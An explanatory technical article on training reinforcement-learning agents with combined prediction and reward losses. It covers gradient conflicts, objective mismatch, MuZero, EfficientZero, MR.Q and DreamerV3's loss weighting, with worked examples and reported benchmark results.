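# Training agents on prediction and reward together: known failure modes of the combined objective

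## How prediction and control losses are combined in one agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a website, and after each action it receives a number, called the reward, that scores how well it is doing. An agent can learn from rewards alone, but many systems train the same neural network to predict what the environment will do next at the same time. This often speeds up learning, but it has also failed in several ways, and the results can depend heavily on how much weight reward and prediction each get in training.

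### Basic terms

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The environment then produces a new observation and a reward, a number that scores the step. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) uses a maze game as one example. The agent sees the maze in first person. It gets +1 for picking up an apple, +10 for reaching the goal, and 0 on all other steps.

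An agent should not simply chase the next reward. What it has to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. The value function estimates the return the agent can expect from its current situation if it keeps following that policy. Later rewards count for less in the return. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with a final reward of 1.0 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the reward is worth 0.86 at the start if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

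Agents that work from images usually have an encoder as the first part of the network. It turns each observation into a shorter list of numbers, called the representation (or latent state). The policy and value function take this representation as their input, so the policy cannot use any detail the encoder drops. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and Murphy gives about 1,024 as the size of a typical encoding.

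A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of the agent's actions, usually the next observation or its encoding, and often the reward as well. An agent can use it to evaluate actions before taking them, or to generate simulated experience for training the policy. Some agents do neither and are trained to predict only because this improves the encoder.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A loss measures how badly the network performs a task. The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction.

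### The weighted sum and where the losses meet

In its general form the combined objective is

L = w_pred L_pred + w_ctrl L_ctrl

The prediction loss L_pred penalises errors in predicting or reconstructing observations or their learned encodings. The control loss L_ctrl covers objectives that help the agent choose actions: predicting reward or value, improving the policy, or imitating demonstrated actions. Predicting reward counts as control because the reward defines the task. The designer usually picks the loss weights w_pred and w_ctrl by hand. In real systems, each loss is often a sum of several terms.

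The gradient of the combined loss is the weighted sum of the gradients of the prediction and control losses. A parameter that affects only one loss gets its gradient from that loss alone, so the two losses can conflict only over the parameters they share. How many parameters they share depends on the agent's design.

The smallest change to an ordinary agent is to add an auxiliary prediction loss on a shared encoder. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), the network that estimates value has an encoder and an output layer. A small extra model predicts the encoder's next representation from the current one, and training minimises its error together with the value error. The policy does not need this model to act, so it can be removed after training.

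UNREAL, the agent that Jaderberg and colleagues built for the maze game, has the same layout with more terms:

L_UNREAL = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ_c L_Q^(c) + λ_RP L_RP

Here the λs are the loss weights. L_A3C trains the policy and the value function, L_VR trains the value function again on stored experience, and L_RP trains the network to predict the next reward from recent frames. The L_Q terms train pixel control, in which the network learns which actions would most change each region of the image. Like prediction, pixel control supplies a training signal when there is no reward, though it is not prediction in the usual sense. According to the paper, an agent with shared parameters "must balance" its main task against the auxiliary ones.

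A world model with a reward head ties the losses together more closely. (A head is a small output network that reads the shared representation.) Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HarmonyDream*, write the objective for Dreamer, a family of agents that learn their behaviour inside a learned model, as

L = w_o L_o + w_r L_r + w_d L_d

L_o is the error in reconstructing the image, and L_r is the error in predicting the reward. L_d is the difference between the representation the model predicts and the one the encoder computes after receiving the real image. L_o and L_d are prediction losses, and L_r is a control loss. The weights on all three are about 1 by default. The policy then trains on trajectories that the model generates, so a poor balance can hurt the policy by leaving out information it needs from the representation or by making the trajectories wrong.

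The two losses share the most parameters when a single network both acts and predicts. Murphy remarks that in large language models the policy and the world model are the same model. Such a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The output is an action when the token is part of a command the agent is writing, and a prediction of an observation when it is part of the environment's reply, such as an error message. A control loss on the commands and a prediction loss on the replies therefore send gradients to nearly all the same parameters. A robot model that outputs both motor commands and future images can have the same structure.

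### Why train on both

The main reason to add a prediction loss is that reward is scarce. In the maze game an untrained agent may wander for a long time before it finds an apple, and until then reward gives it almost no information about which features of the image matter. Observations arrive at every step, so with a prediction loss the agent learns from all its experience, rewarded or not. *Loss is its own Reward* (2016) says that "reward captures the task while self-supervision captures the environment", where self-supervision means training on targets taken from the observations themselves.

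A drawback of the prediction loss is that it includes parts of the observation that are irrelevant to the task, such as moving clouds, wall textures and camera noise. Murphy describes a model with limited capacity that uses it on background pixels and fails to learn a small moving object, because getting the background right lowers the average error more. A big enough network with enough data could learn both, but an agent is nearly always simpler than its environment. Ma and colleagues found that image prediction can crowd out reward prediction, because the image loss is usually far larger, but that a Dreamer agent without the image loss learned poorly and erratically.

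### When the gradients conflict

Two parameters are enough to show how one loss can cancel the other. Suppose that at some point in training the gradients on the shared parameters are

g_pred = (3, 1) and g_ctrl = (−1, 1)

Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) for the prediction loss and (−1, 1) for the control loss. The two gradients have the same sign for the second parameter and opposite signs for the first. With equal weights, the combined gradient is (2, 2), and training changes the parameters by −η(2, 2), where η is a small step size. If the step is short enough to ignore curvature, each loss falls by η times the dot product of its own gradient and the combined gradient. The prediction loss therefore falls by η(2 × 3 + 2 × 1) = 8η. The control loss doesn't change, because 2 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 0, although a step on the control loss alone would have reduced it.

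Doubling the control weight changes the combined gradient to (3, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (1, 3). Its overlap with g_ctrl is 2, so the control loss now falls. Other weights give the following, with w_pred fixed at 1:

| w_ctrl | Combined gradient | Change in control loss | Change in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | rises by 1η | falls by 9η |
| 1 | (2, 2) | none | falls by 8η |
| 2 | (1, 3) | falls by 2η | falls by 6η |
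| 5 | (−2, 6) | falls by 8η | none |

With a weight between 1 and 5, both losses improve. Below 1, the step makes control worse even though the total loss falls, so the training curve still looks healthy. In a real network, nobody knows this range in advance, and it shifts as the gradients change, so a weight that works early in training may be wrong later.

The arithmetic example does not show how often gradients conflict in real agents. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* reports that its auxiliary self-prediction loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper's conjecture is that the extra loss helps the network retain information when reward is uninformative, but interferes when reward already gives a clear direction. Conflicting gradients would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of network capacity.

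### Objective mismatch

Gradients can conflict only over shared parameters, but a related problem arises even when the predictor and the policy share none. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem objective mismatch. Training selects a model for its accuracy, but the agent uses the model to get reward, and a model with lower prediction error does not necessarily yield a better policy.

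Suppose an agent must pull one of two levers. A lamp will then turn on or off with equal probability, and the correct lever is the one that matches the lamp's state. Each observation shows the lamp and some trees moving in the wind. Model A predicts the trees well, with a squared error of 1, but always predicts 0.5 for the lamp, halfway between off (0) and on (1), which adds 0.25. Model B predicts the lamp perfectly but the trees badly, with a squared error of 4. Although Model A has the lower total error (1.25 against 4), an agent using it pulls the correct lever only half the time, while an agent using Model B always does.

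There was a theoretical reason to expect accuracy to pay off. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's return in the model can differ from its return in the real environment. In the version they give, the limit is the sum of two terms. One grows as the policy departs from the policy that collected the data. The other is

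√2 γ R_max √ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest possible reward and ε is the model's average error, measured as a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). A perfect model would bring this term to zero. For an imperfect one the guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01 the term comes to about 1,400, while no return can exceed 100. So the lemma leaves plenty of room for an accurate model to produce a bad policy.

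Lambert and colleagues tested whether more accurate models lead to higher reward on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. They trained 1,000 models for the cart and 2,400 for the cheetah, and used each with a planner that chose actions. Models that assigned higher likelihood to the real outcomes in expert trajectories also tended to earn more reward. They found no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread over the whole range of states. Accuracy seems to matter mainly in the states a good policy visits.

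They also deliberately searched for a bad model. Starting from a cart model that earned a reward of 176, they adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, and the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that models that predict accurately but earn low reward exist close to good ones. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such models, since ordinary training does not search for them.

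They tried giving more weight to training data near an expert trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good trajectory beforehand. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers with other remedies, many of them built on value equivalence, which requires a model to match the environment only in the values it leads to. They still call the relationship between model learning and policy optimisation "highly nuanced", and cite work that found diminishing gains from extra accuracy. How much the mismatch matters may also depend on the setting. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the mismatch as often acceptable when an agent has a single fixed task, but critical when the environment changes.

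Large video models show a similar gap. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had agents plan using clips generated by these models. In one task, the agent moves around a building to identify a partly hidden object. It succeeded 50.27% of the time without a world model and 58.26% with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. A model about a tenth that size reached 60.98% after further training on examples of actions and their results. The researchers conclude that responding correctly to actions matters more than visual quality, though their highest score, 64.79%, came from a commercial generator without that extra training. On robot manipulation, the best model raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or about four more episodes in 200. These experiments test planning with models that are already trained, so they don't directly measure the effects of joint training.

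How much prediction helps robots act remains an open question. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks and found only 11 that explicitly compare policies with and without a world model. Benchmarks that score only predictions can miss control failures because, as *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) points out, small errors can accumulate and break control once an agent acts on them repeatedly.

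### Kinds of failure

Combined training can fail when one loss dominates, supplying most of the gradient, so that the shared parameters barely improve on the other. Agents that predict their own future representations can suffer representation collapse, because a network that gives every observation the same representation makes that prediction trivial. In model exploitation, the policy finds actions that score well only because the learned model is wrong about them, and then does badly in the real environment. Adding a control loss to a network pretrained on large collections of images or text can also overwrite its useful features. Adjusting the loss weights is the obvious remedy when one loss dominates, but it may not prevent model exploitation, because the model's errors can remain at any setting of the weights.

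## Learning from reward alone: image-based control and MuZero

An agent trained without a prediction loss cannot have a conflict between prediction and control objectives. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the broadest argument that an agent could do without a prediction loss. They hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence, including perception, language and generalisation, with no separate objective for each. On this view, an agent that needs to predict its environment would learn to do so because prediction helps it earn reward.

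The usual objection to learning from reward alone is that reward carries too little information, even when it arrives at every step. In a typical image-based control task, the agent receives three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers, but only one number as its reward. Reward could be enough in the long run, but learning from it could still be too slow for a physical robot. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that the board-game program AlphaZero played 21 million games in training, which would take a person playing five games a day about 11,500 years.

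### Robot control from images

In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how much worse an agent does when it has to learn from images. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains two networks. The critic estimates the return expected after a given action, and the actor is the policy, trained to favour actions the critic rates highly. One SAC agent received the true state of a simulated robot, such as its joint positions and velocities. Another received only images and had to train its encoder from reward. For comparison, they listed PlaNet, which learns a world model from images and plans with it. The scores below are averages after 1,000 to 3,000 episodes, depending on the task, out of a maximum of 1,000.

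| Task | SAC from images | PlaNet from images | SAC from true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 33 | 949 | 974 |
| Reacher, easy | 121 | 949 | 953 |
| Cheetah, run | 366 | 701 | 836 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 593 | 861 | 981 |
| Finger, spin | 645 | 659 | 945 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 758 | 802 | 860 |

SAC did worse from images on every task and learned almost nothing on walking. PlaNet nearly closed the gap on walking and reaching but was barely better than SAC at spinning. PlaNet also chooses actions differently from SAC, so the differences in their scores can't be attributed to the prediction losses alone.

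To isolate it, Yarats and colleagues added an autoencoder to SAC. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the image into a representation, and a decoder trained to rebuild the image from that representation. They began with a β-VAE, an autoencoder that samples its representation from a distribution the encoder outputs. A KL term with weight β keeps this distribution close to a fixed one.

The researchers first kept the losses separate. They trained the β-VAE on images from a random policy, then froze the encoder and trained SAC on its representation. Updating the β-VAE more often as new images came in improved the scores, but even with an update after every policy update, the agent scored lower than SAC given the true state. They attributed this to the representation not being adapted to the task.

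They then let the reconstruction, critic and actor gradients all update the encoder. Training became unstable, and the agent did worse than when the losses were separate, even with the best β they could find. They traced the instability to the random sampling in the β-VAE and to the actor's gradient. Smaller values of β, which reduce the randomness, gave better results, and blocking the actor's gradient before it reached the shared encoder improved scores considerably.

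The actor's gradient does harm because the actor learns by matching its action probabilities to the critic's ratings. When both networks share an encoder, updating the encoder to suit the actor also changes those ratings, so the actor's target changes as it learns. The critic's gradient alone can supply the task information, because in SAC the ideal policy follows directly from the critic's estimates.

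The final agent, SAC+AE, uses an autoencoder without random sampling, and only the reconstruction and critic gradients update its encoder. It clearly outperformed SAC trained from images and matched PlaNet. Joint training works here, but it depends on which losses update the encoder, which the loss weights do not determine. Yarats and colleagues removed a conflict between the actor and critic losses, and changing the weight on reconstruction would not have removed it while both losses still updated the encoder.

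Two further experiments bear on why reconstruction helped. In the first, the researchers trained the decoder to output the robot's true state instead of the image. The state contains just what the task needs, but predicting it helped less than they expected and made the ball-catching agent worse. They suspect that so few numbers give too weak an error signal to train a large encoder, which fits the argument about information per step. In the second, they added bouncing coloured balls to the background. PlaNet's scores fell sharply, while SAC+AE held up well even though its decoder also had to reconstruct the balls. Predicting how distractors will move may do more harm than reconstructing them, but the agents also differ in other ways.

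Reward-only training from images can work despite these results. D4PG, an agent that learns directly from images without a world model, reached scores similar to those of SAC+AE, but agents of its kind take tens of millions of steps. Ye and colleagues cite later work in which data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) did better than adding a loss on the representation. Part of the gap in the table was therefore due to how SAC used its images, and a prediction loss was only one way to narrow it.

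### MuZero's loss

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known agent whose world model is trained without any loss on observations. One network encodes recent observations into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value.

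MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. The search tries sequences of actions in the learned model, concentrates on those that look promising, and counts how often it tries each first action. The actions with the highest counts are usually better than the ones the policy network would have picked, so the counts can serve as the network's training target.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first observation, and runs the model forward K = 5 steps using the actions that it really took. The loss is

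L_MuZero = Σ_k [ L_reward(k) + L_value(k) + L_policy(k) ] + c‖θ‖²

where k runs from 0, the encoded observation, to K.

The terms are as follows:

- L_reward(k) compares the reward predicted at step k with the reward that the agent received.
- L_value(k) compares the predicted value with a target. In Atari games, the target is the discounted sum of the next n real rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them. In board games it is the final result.
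- L_policy(k) compares the predicted policy with the share of the search's visits that each action received.
- c‖θ‖² penalises large values of the network's parameters θ.

MuZero's reward, value and policy terms are all control losses, and their targets come from rewards and from a search that uses predicted rewards and values. No term compares a hidden state with an image or the encoding of a later observation. The hidden state can therefore leave out anything that doesn't help predict reward, value or policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the model has much less to remember and predict.

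With enough data, MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. On 57 Atari games, it reached a median of 2,041% of the human score after 20 billion frames. A version that used less data reached 731% with 200 million frames per game. UNREAL, the agent with pixel control, had reached 250% with 250 million frames and settings tuned for each game. These agents differ in far more than their losses, but MuZero shows that an agent can play very well from images without a loss on observations.

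MuZero's search seems to have contributed a good deal to its learning. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's loss on Ms. Pacman with Q-learning, which trains action values from reward without a search, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They conjecture that the search provides a stronger training signal. The amount an agent can learn from reward depends partly on how much computation is used to turn that reward into training targets.

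### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a theory of why such a model can be good enough. It rests on the Bellman update, the basic step of value-based planning. Given a function v that assigns a value to every state, the update for a policy π is

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where A is the action that π picks in state s and S′ is the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

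Suppose an agent in a hallway can go left or right, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and no reward for the move itself. Going left leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, each worth 10. Going right leads to a garden worth 6. An accurate model gives left a value of 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 9 and right a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. A simpler model predicts that left always leads to the red room. It predicts the wrong room half the time, but it gives the same two values, so a planner goes left with either model.

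If the blue room becomes worth 0, the two models are no longer equivalent. The accurate model now gives left a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the planner goes right, while the simpler model still gives it 9, so the planner goes left.

Grimm and colleagues proved the general version of this. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. With 10 states and 2 actions, for example, the transition probabilities have 180 degrees of freedom. Matching the updates for two independent policies and five independent functions leaves at most 100, and matching them for ten independent functions leaves none. They also proved that the model that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even when the agent could have represented one that is. This is the same objective mismatch as in the example of the lamp and the trees, and it is the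 theoretical case for leaving out the prediction loss.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a value-equivalence loss, but only for the policy that collected the data. Planning is useful because it finds a better policy, and the result does not guarantee that the model evaluates that policy accurately.

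### Accuracy for other policies

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, using deterministic versions of all three. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave.

The models were accurate a step or two ahead. The error grew with the length of the action sequence, even for the agent's own policy and within the 5 or 10 steps covered in training. It was also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate value estimates for the policies the same agents adopted later. A planner using such a model may miss a better policy because the model underestimates its value.

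To test how this affected planning, He and colleagues ran the search without the policy network, which normally steers it towards some actions over others, or the value network, which normally estimates the reward beyond the last step. Instead, they gave all actions equal preference and estimated values by random play inside the model. The search still worked to some extent in Cart Pole. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, although the same kind of search did much better there with the true environment as its model.

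In ordinary use this weakness is hard to see, because the policy network keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He et al. speculate that MuZero's model matters less for planning than for giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies. They did not test whether a model trained with a prediction loss would generalise better, though they expect it might when data are scarce.

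### Adding prediction to MuZero

Ye and colleagues supplied part of the missing comparison when they developed EfficientZero, a version of MuZero designed to learn from small amounts of data. They argue that none of MuZero's losses gives the model enough to learn from, because rewards are single numbers and often zero, value targets rely on the agent's own noisy estimates, and policy targets come from a search that itself needs a good model.

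Their main remedy is a consistency loss. The model predicts the next hidden state, and the loss pulls that prediction towards the encoder's hidden state for the next real observation. A stop-gradient on the encoding makes it act as a fixed target. Each comparison involves at least a few hundred numbers, whereas a reward is a single number. This is self-prediction, so the model never has to reconstruct the image.

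EfficientZero also predicts the sum of rewards over several steps instead of the exact step at which each reward arrives, and it corrects value targets that come from old data. Ye and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play in each. In the table, scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |
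| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Without the summed rewards | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without the value correction | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Removing the consistency loss hurt EfficientZero's performance the most, reducing its median score across games by more than two thirds. The median is a better guide than the mean because it does not depend on a few outliers. Breakout alone, where EfficientZero scored about 14 times the human level, accounts for more than a quarter of its mean.

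Ye and colleagues also examined where reward-only training had failed. They froze the trained networks and taught a separate decoder to turn hidden states back into images. The decoder could reconstruct the current observation whether or not the networks had been trained with the consistency loss, but it could reconstruct images from predicted hidden states only if they had. At least in the game shown, reward alone was enough to train an encoder that kept the image information, but not a model that could preserve it when predicting future states.

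In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested whether prediction also helps in situations the agent has not met. They trained agents on 500 levels of each of the 16 games in Procgen, which generates levels automatically, and tested them on new levels. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, MuZero scored 0.50. Adding image reconstruction raised this to 0.57. A contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell the real future observation from unrelated ones, gave 0.63, and self-prediction gave 0.64. With the contrastive loss, MuZero matched its original final score using a third of the data.

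The benefit of the extra losses depended on variety in the training data. They barely helped with only 10 training levels but helped a lot with 100 or more. In the game Chaser, a decoder could recover the character's exact position from plain MuZero's current hidden state but not from its predictions five steps ahead. Adding reconstruction fixed this. Reward had not taught the model to keep the character's position, even though position clearly matters in a chase and value equivalence only permits a model to drop information that has no bearing on value.

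Prediction helped much less on new tasks. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection and tested them on tasks with different reward functions. With no further training, MuZero succeeded 26.5% of the time after 10 tasks and 17.7% after 45. With reconstruction, the figures were 25.0% and 18.5%. After further training on the new tasks, the agents with reconstruction had somewhat higher final success rates (97.5% against 94.1%, and 81.7% against 76.7%), but the researchers saw no advantage when they counted failures over all of that further training. One of their explanations is that MuZero's losses favour features that mattered for the old rewards, as in the hallway example when the blue room loses its value. Another is that the agent must still discover by trial what the new task rewards, because it can't work this out from knowledge of the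 environment's dynamics.

### Prediction for the encoder, reward for the policy

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents the theory behind MuZero, describing value-aware models as inaccurate by design about observations in general but accurate about values. However, agents developed since MuZero often add a prediction loss to improve their representations and don't use the model for planning.

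Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent called MR.Q on the hypothesis that the real benefit of training a world model lies in the representation. MR.Q never plans or generates simulated experience. Its encoder turns a state s and action a into a vector z_sa, and in simplified form trains on

L = E[ (z_sa · w_r − r)² ] + λ E[ (z_sa · W_p − z̄_s′)² ]

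The first term is the loss for predicting the reward, and the second is the loss for predicting the representation of the next state. The weights w_r and W_p are trained together with the encoder. The full version adds a loss for predicting whether the episode has ended and applies the losses over several steps.

The idea comes from the case where value is a weighted sum of the features in z_sa. In that case, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that learning values directly gives the same solution as computing them from learned reward and transition models. The error in the values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a combination of the reward and transition errors. This bound is loose, since the factor is 100 when γ = 0.99, but it gives a reason to expect that features good for predicting rewards and transitions will also be good for estimating value. MR.Q uses a neural network as its value function to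 allow for features that fit only approximately.

MR.Q trains the value function and the policy on the encoder's output, using separate losses that do not update the encoder. Yarats and colleagues blocked only the actor's gradient from reaching the encoder, while MR.Q also blocks the critic's. Yarats and colleagues had found that an encoder trained only on reconstruction was poorly suited to the task, but MR.Q's encoder also learns to predict reward, which gives it information about the task. Two other choices keep the training stable. The prediction target represents the next state but not the next action, so it does not shift whenever the policy changes. The target also comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which reduces the risk of representation collapse.

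Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 environments from four benchmarks, using the same settings for all of them. On average, it was competitive with specialised agents and with general agents that plan or learn inside a world model, and it ran much faster than those general agents. These results support their hypothesis but don't prove it, because MR.Q also borrows several other techniques known to help. MR.Q also still uses loss weights, since λ sets how much predicting the next representation counts relative to predicting reward.

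## Dreamer: how its prediction losses are weighted

Dreamer depends on prediction far more than MuZero or MR.Q does, because its policy learns entirely from trajectories that a world model generates. MuZero has no loss on observations, and MR.Q uses prediction only to train its encoder.

The first version of Dreamer could only handle continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which reached human-level scores on Atari games but needed different loss weights for Atari and robot control. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), used a single set of weights for more than 150 tasks.

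### From observations to imagined trajectories

At each time step t, DreamerV3's world model goes through five steps:

1. The sequence model, a recurrent network, updates a memory h_t from the previous memory, representation and action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
2. The encoder takes the memory and the new observation x_t and outputs a probability distribution q(z_t | h_t, x_t). The representation z_t is a random sample from this distribution.
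3. The dynamics predictor tries to match the encoder's distribution from the memory alone, without the observation. Its output is p(z_t | h_t).
4. The decoder reconstructs the observation from h_t and z_t.
5. The reward head predicts the reward r_t from h_t and z_t, and another head predicts whether the episode continues.

The memory holds information that a single image lacks, such as which way a ball is moving. The representation is a list of categorical variables, each taking one of a fixed set of values. DreamerV2 used 32 variables with 32 possible values each.

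The dynamics predictor lets the model run without new observations. To imagine a trajectory, Dreamer starts from the representation of a stored observation. The actor (the policy) picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next representation in place of the encoder. The reward head predicts the reward at each step. The trajectory ends after 15 steps, and the critic estimates the return beyond that point. Imagining a step takes little compute because it doesn't require the decoder. DreamerV2 trained each Atari policy on 468 billion imagined states, roughly 10,000 times the number of real observations.

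The critic learns to predict the return from these trajectories. The actor learns to make an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic estimated. The agent then acts in the real environment, stores the new data and trains the world model on it. The new data also helps correct errors in the model. Without this correction, the policy can learn to exploit those errors (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*).

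The actor and critic losses on imagined trajectories do not change the world model. DreamerV3 also applies a second critic loss to stored real trajectories. Hafner and colleagues list value prediction among the signals that shape DreamerV3's representation, so the gradient of this second loss apparently reaches the world model.

| Loss | Weight in DreamerV3 | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1 | World model |
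| Reward and continuation | 1 | World model |
| Dynamics | 1 | World model, mainly the dynamics predictor and sequence model |
| Representation | 0.1 | World model, mainly the encoder |
| Critic, imagined trajectories | 1 | Critic |
| Critic, stored trajectories | 0.3 | Critic and apparently the world model |
| Actor | 1 | Actor |

### The world-model loss

At each time step, the loss for the world model is

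L = 1 · L_pred + 1 · L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

with

L_pred = −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(z_t | h_t, x_t)) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ sg(p(z_t | h_t)) ])

where c_t records whether the episode continues and sg is the stop-gradient. The three terms of L_pred are the errors in reconstructing the observation, predicting the reward and predicting whether the episode continues. Despite its name, L_pred therefore includes a control loss, and reward prediction has the same weight as reconstruction. In the notation of Ma and colleagues, L_o and L_r both belong to L_pred, while L_d splits into L_dyn and L_rep.

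L_dyn and L_rep always have the same value, because both measure the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the predictor's, but their gradients differ. L_dyn applies a stop-gradient to the encoder's output, so training moves the predictor towards the encoder. L_rep applies it to the predictor's output, so training moves the encoder towards the predictor.

Suppose a door leads to one of 20 rooms with equal probability. Once the agent is through the door, the image shows which room it is in, and the encoder records this with near certainty. The predictor doesn't receive the image, so its best prediction gives each room a probability of 1/20. The KL divergence is then ln 20, or about 3 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). L_dyn can't reduce this divergence because the predictor is already optimal, but L_rep can reduce it by making the encoder less certain about the room. If the encoder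 recorded nothing about the room, the divergence would be zero.

Dreamer needs some of this pressure on the encoder because imagined trajectories are made of predicted representations. The predictor also samples each variable in z_t separately, which makes imagining fast but means it can't capture links between the variables that the memory doesn't already explain. L_rep pushes the encoder towards representations that this simple predictor can model.

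### Too much detail or too little

If L_rep has too much weight, the encoder discards anything hard to predict, which in the extreme case leads to representation collapse. Reconstruction works against this, because the decoder can't rebuild different images from identical representations. If L_rep has too little weight, the encoder keeps details that the predictor can't predict, and imagined trajectories become unreliable.

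How strongly the KL loss should push the model towards simpler representations depends on the images. Hafner and colleagues explain that complex scenes, such as 3D environments, need a strong push because they contain many details that don't matter for control. Games with simple graphics need a weaker one because a few pixels may decide the outcome. DreamerV2 multiplied its KL loss by 1.0 for continuous control and by 0.1 for Atari.

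A simplified example shows why one weight can't suit both cases. Suppose the KL loss has a single weight β, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the decoder's loss is half the squared error summed over all pixels. A one-pixel ball bounces off a bumper and is equally likely to land in any of eight places. Recording where it landed adds ln 8 = 2.08 nats to the KL divergence. If the representation leaves this out, the decoder does best by drawing a faint ball in all eight places, for a loss of 0.44.

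Now suppose the wind moves some leaves into one of eight equally likely arrangements, each brightening a different set of 40 pixels by 0.2. Recording the arrangement adds the same 2.08 nats, but leaving it out gives an error of 0.70.

| Detail | Reconstruction error avoided | KL cost at β = 1 | KL cost at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.44 | 2.08 | 0.21 |
| Leaves | 0.70 | 2.08 | 0.21 |

The encoder gets the lowest total loss by dropping both details when β = 1 and by keeping both when β = 0.1. When β is between about 0.21 and 0.34, it does best to keep the leaves and drop the ball. No value of β favours keeping the ball and dropping the leaves, because the reconstruction loss depends on how much a detail changes the image, not on how much it matters to the task. Reward prediction can favour keeping the ball, but only if its loss is large enough to influence the encoder. HarmonyDream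 addresses the problem of this loss being too small.

Something like this may have happened in the Atari game Video Pinball, the one clear exception to DreamerV2's good results against earlier agents. The ball takes up a single pixel, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that reconstruction gave too weak a training signal for the model to learn to represent it. The problem does not seem to be inherent in reconstruction. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the DreamerV3 paper, reports a Video Pinball score of 940,631 for DreamerV3 and 775,304 for MuZero, although DreamerV3's network was also about ten times the size of DreamerV2's.

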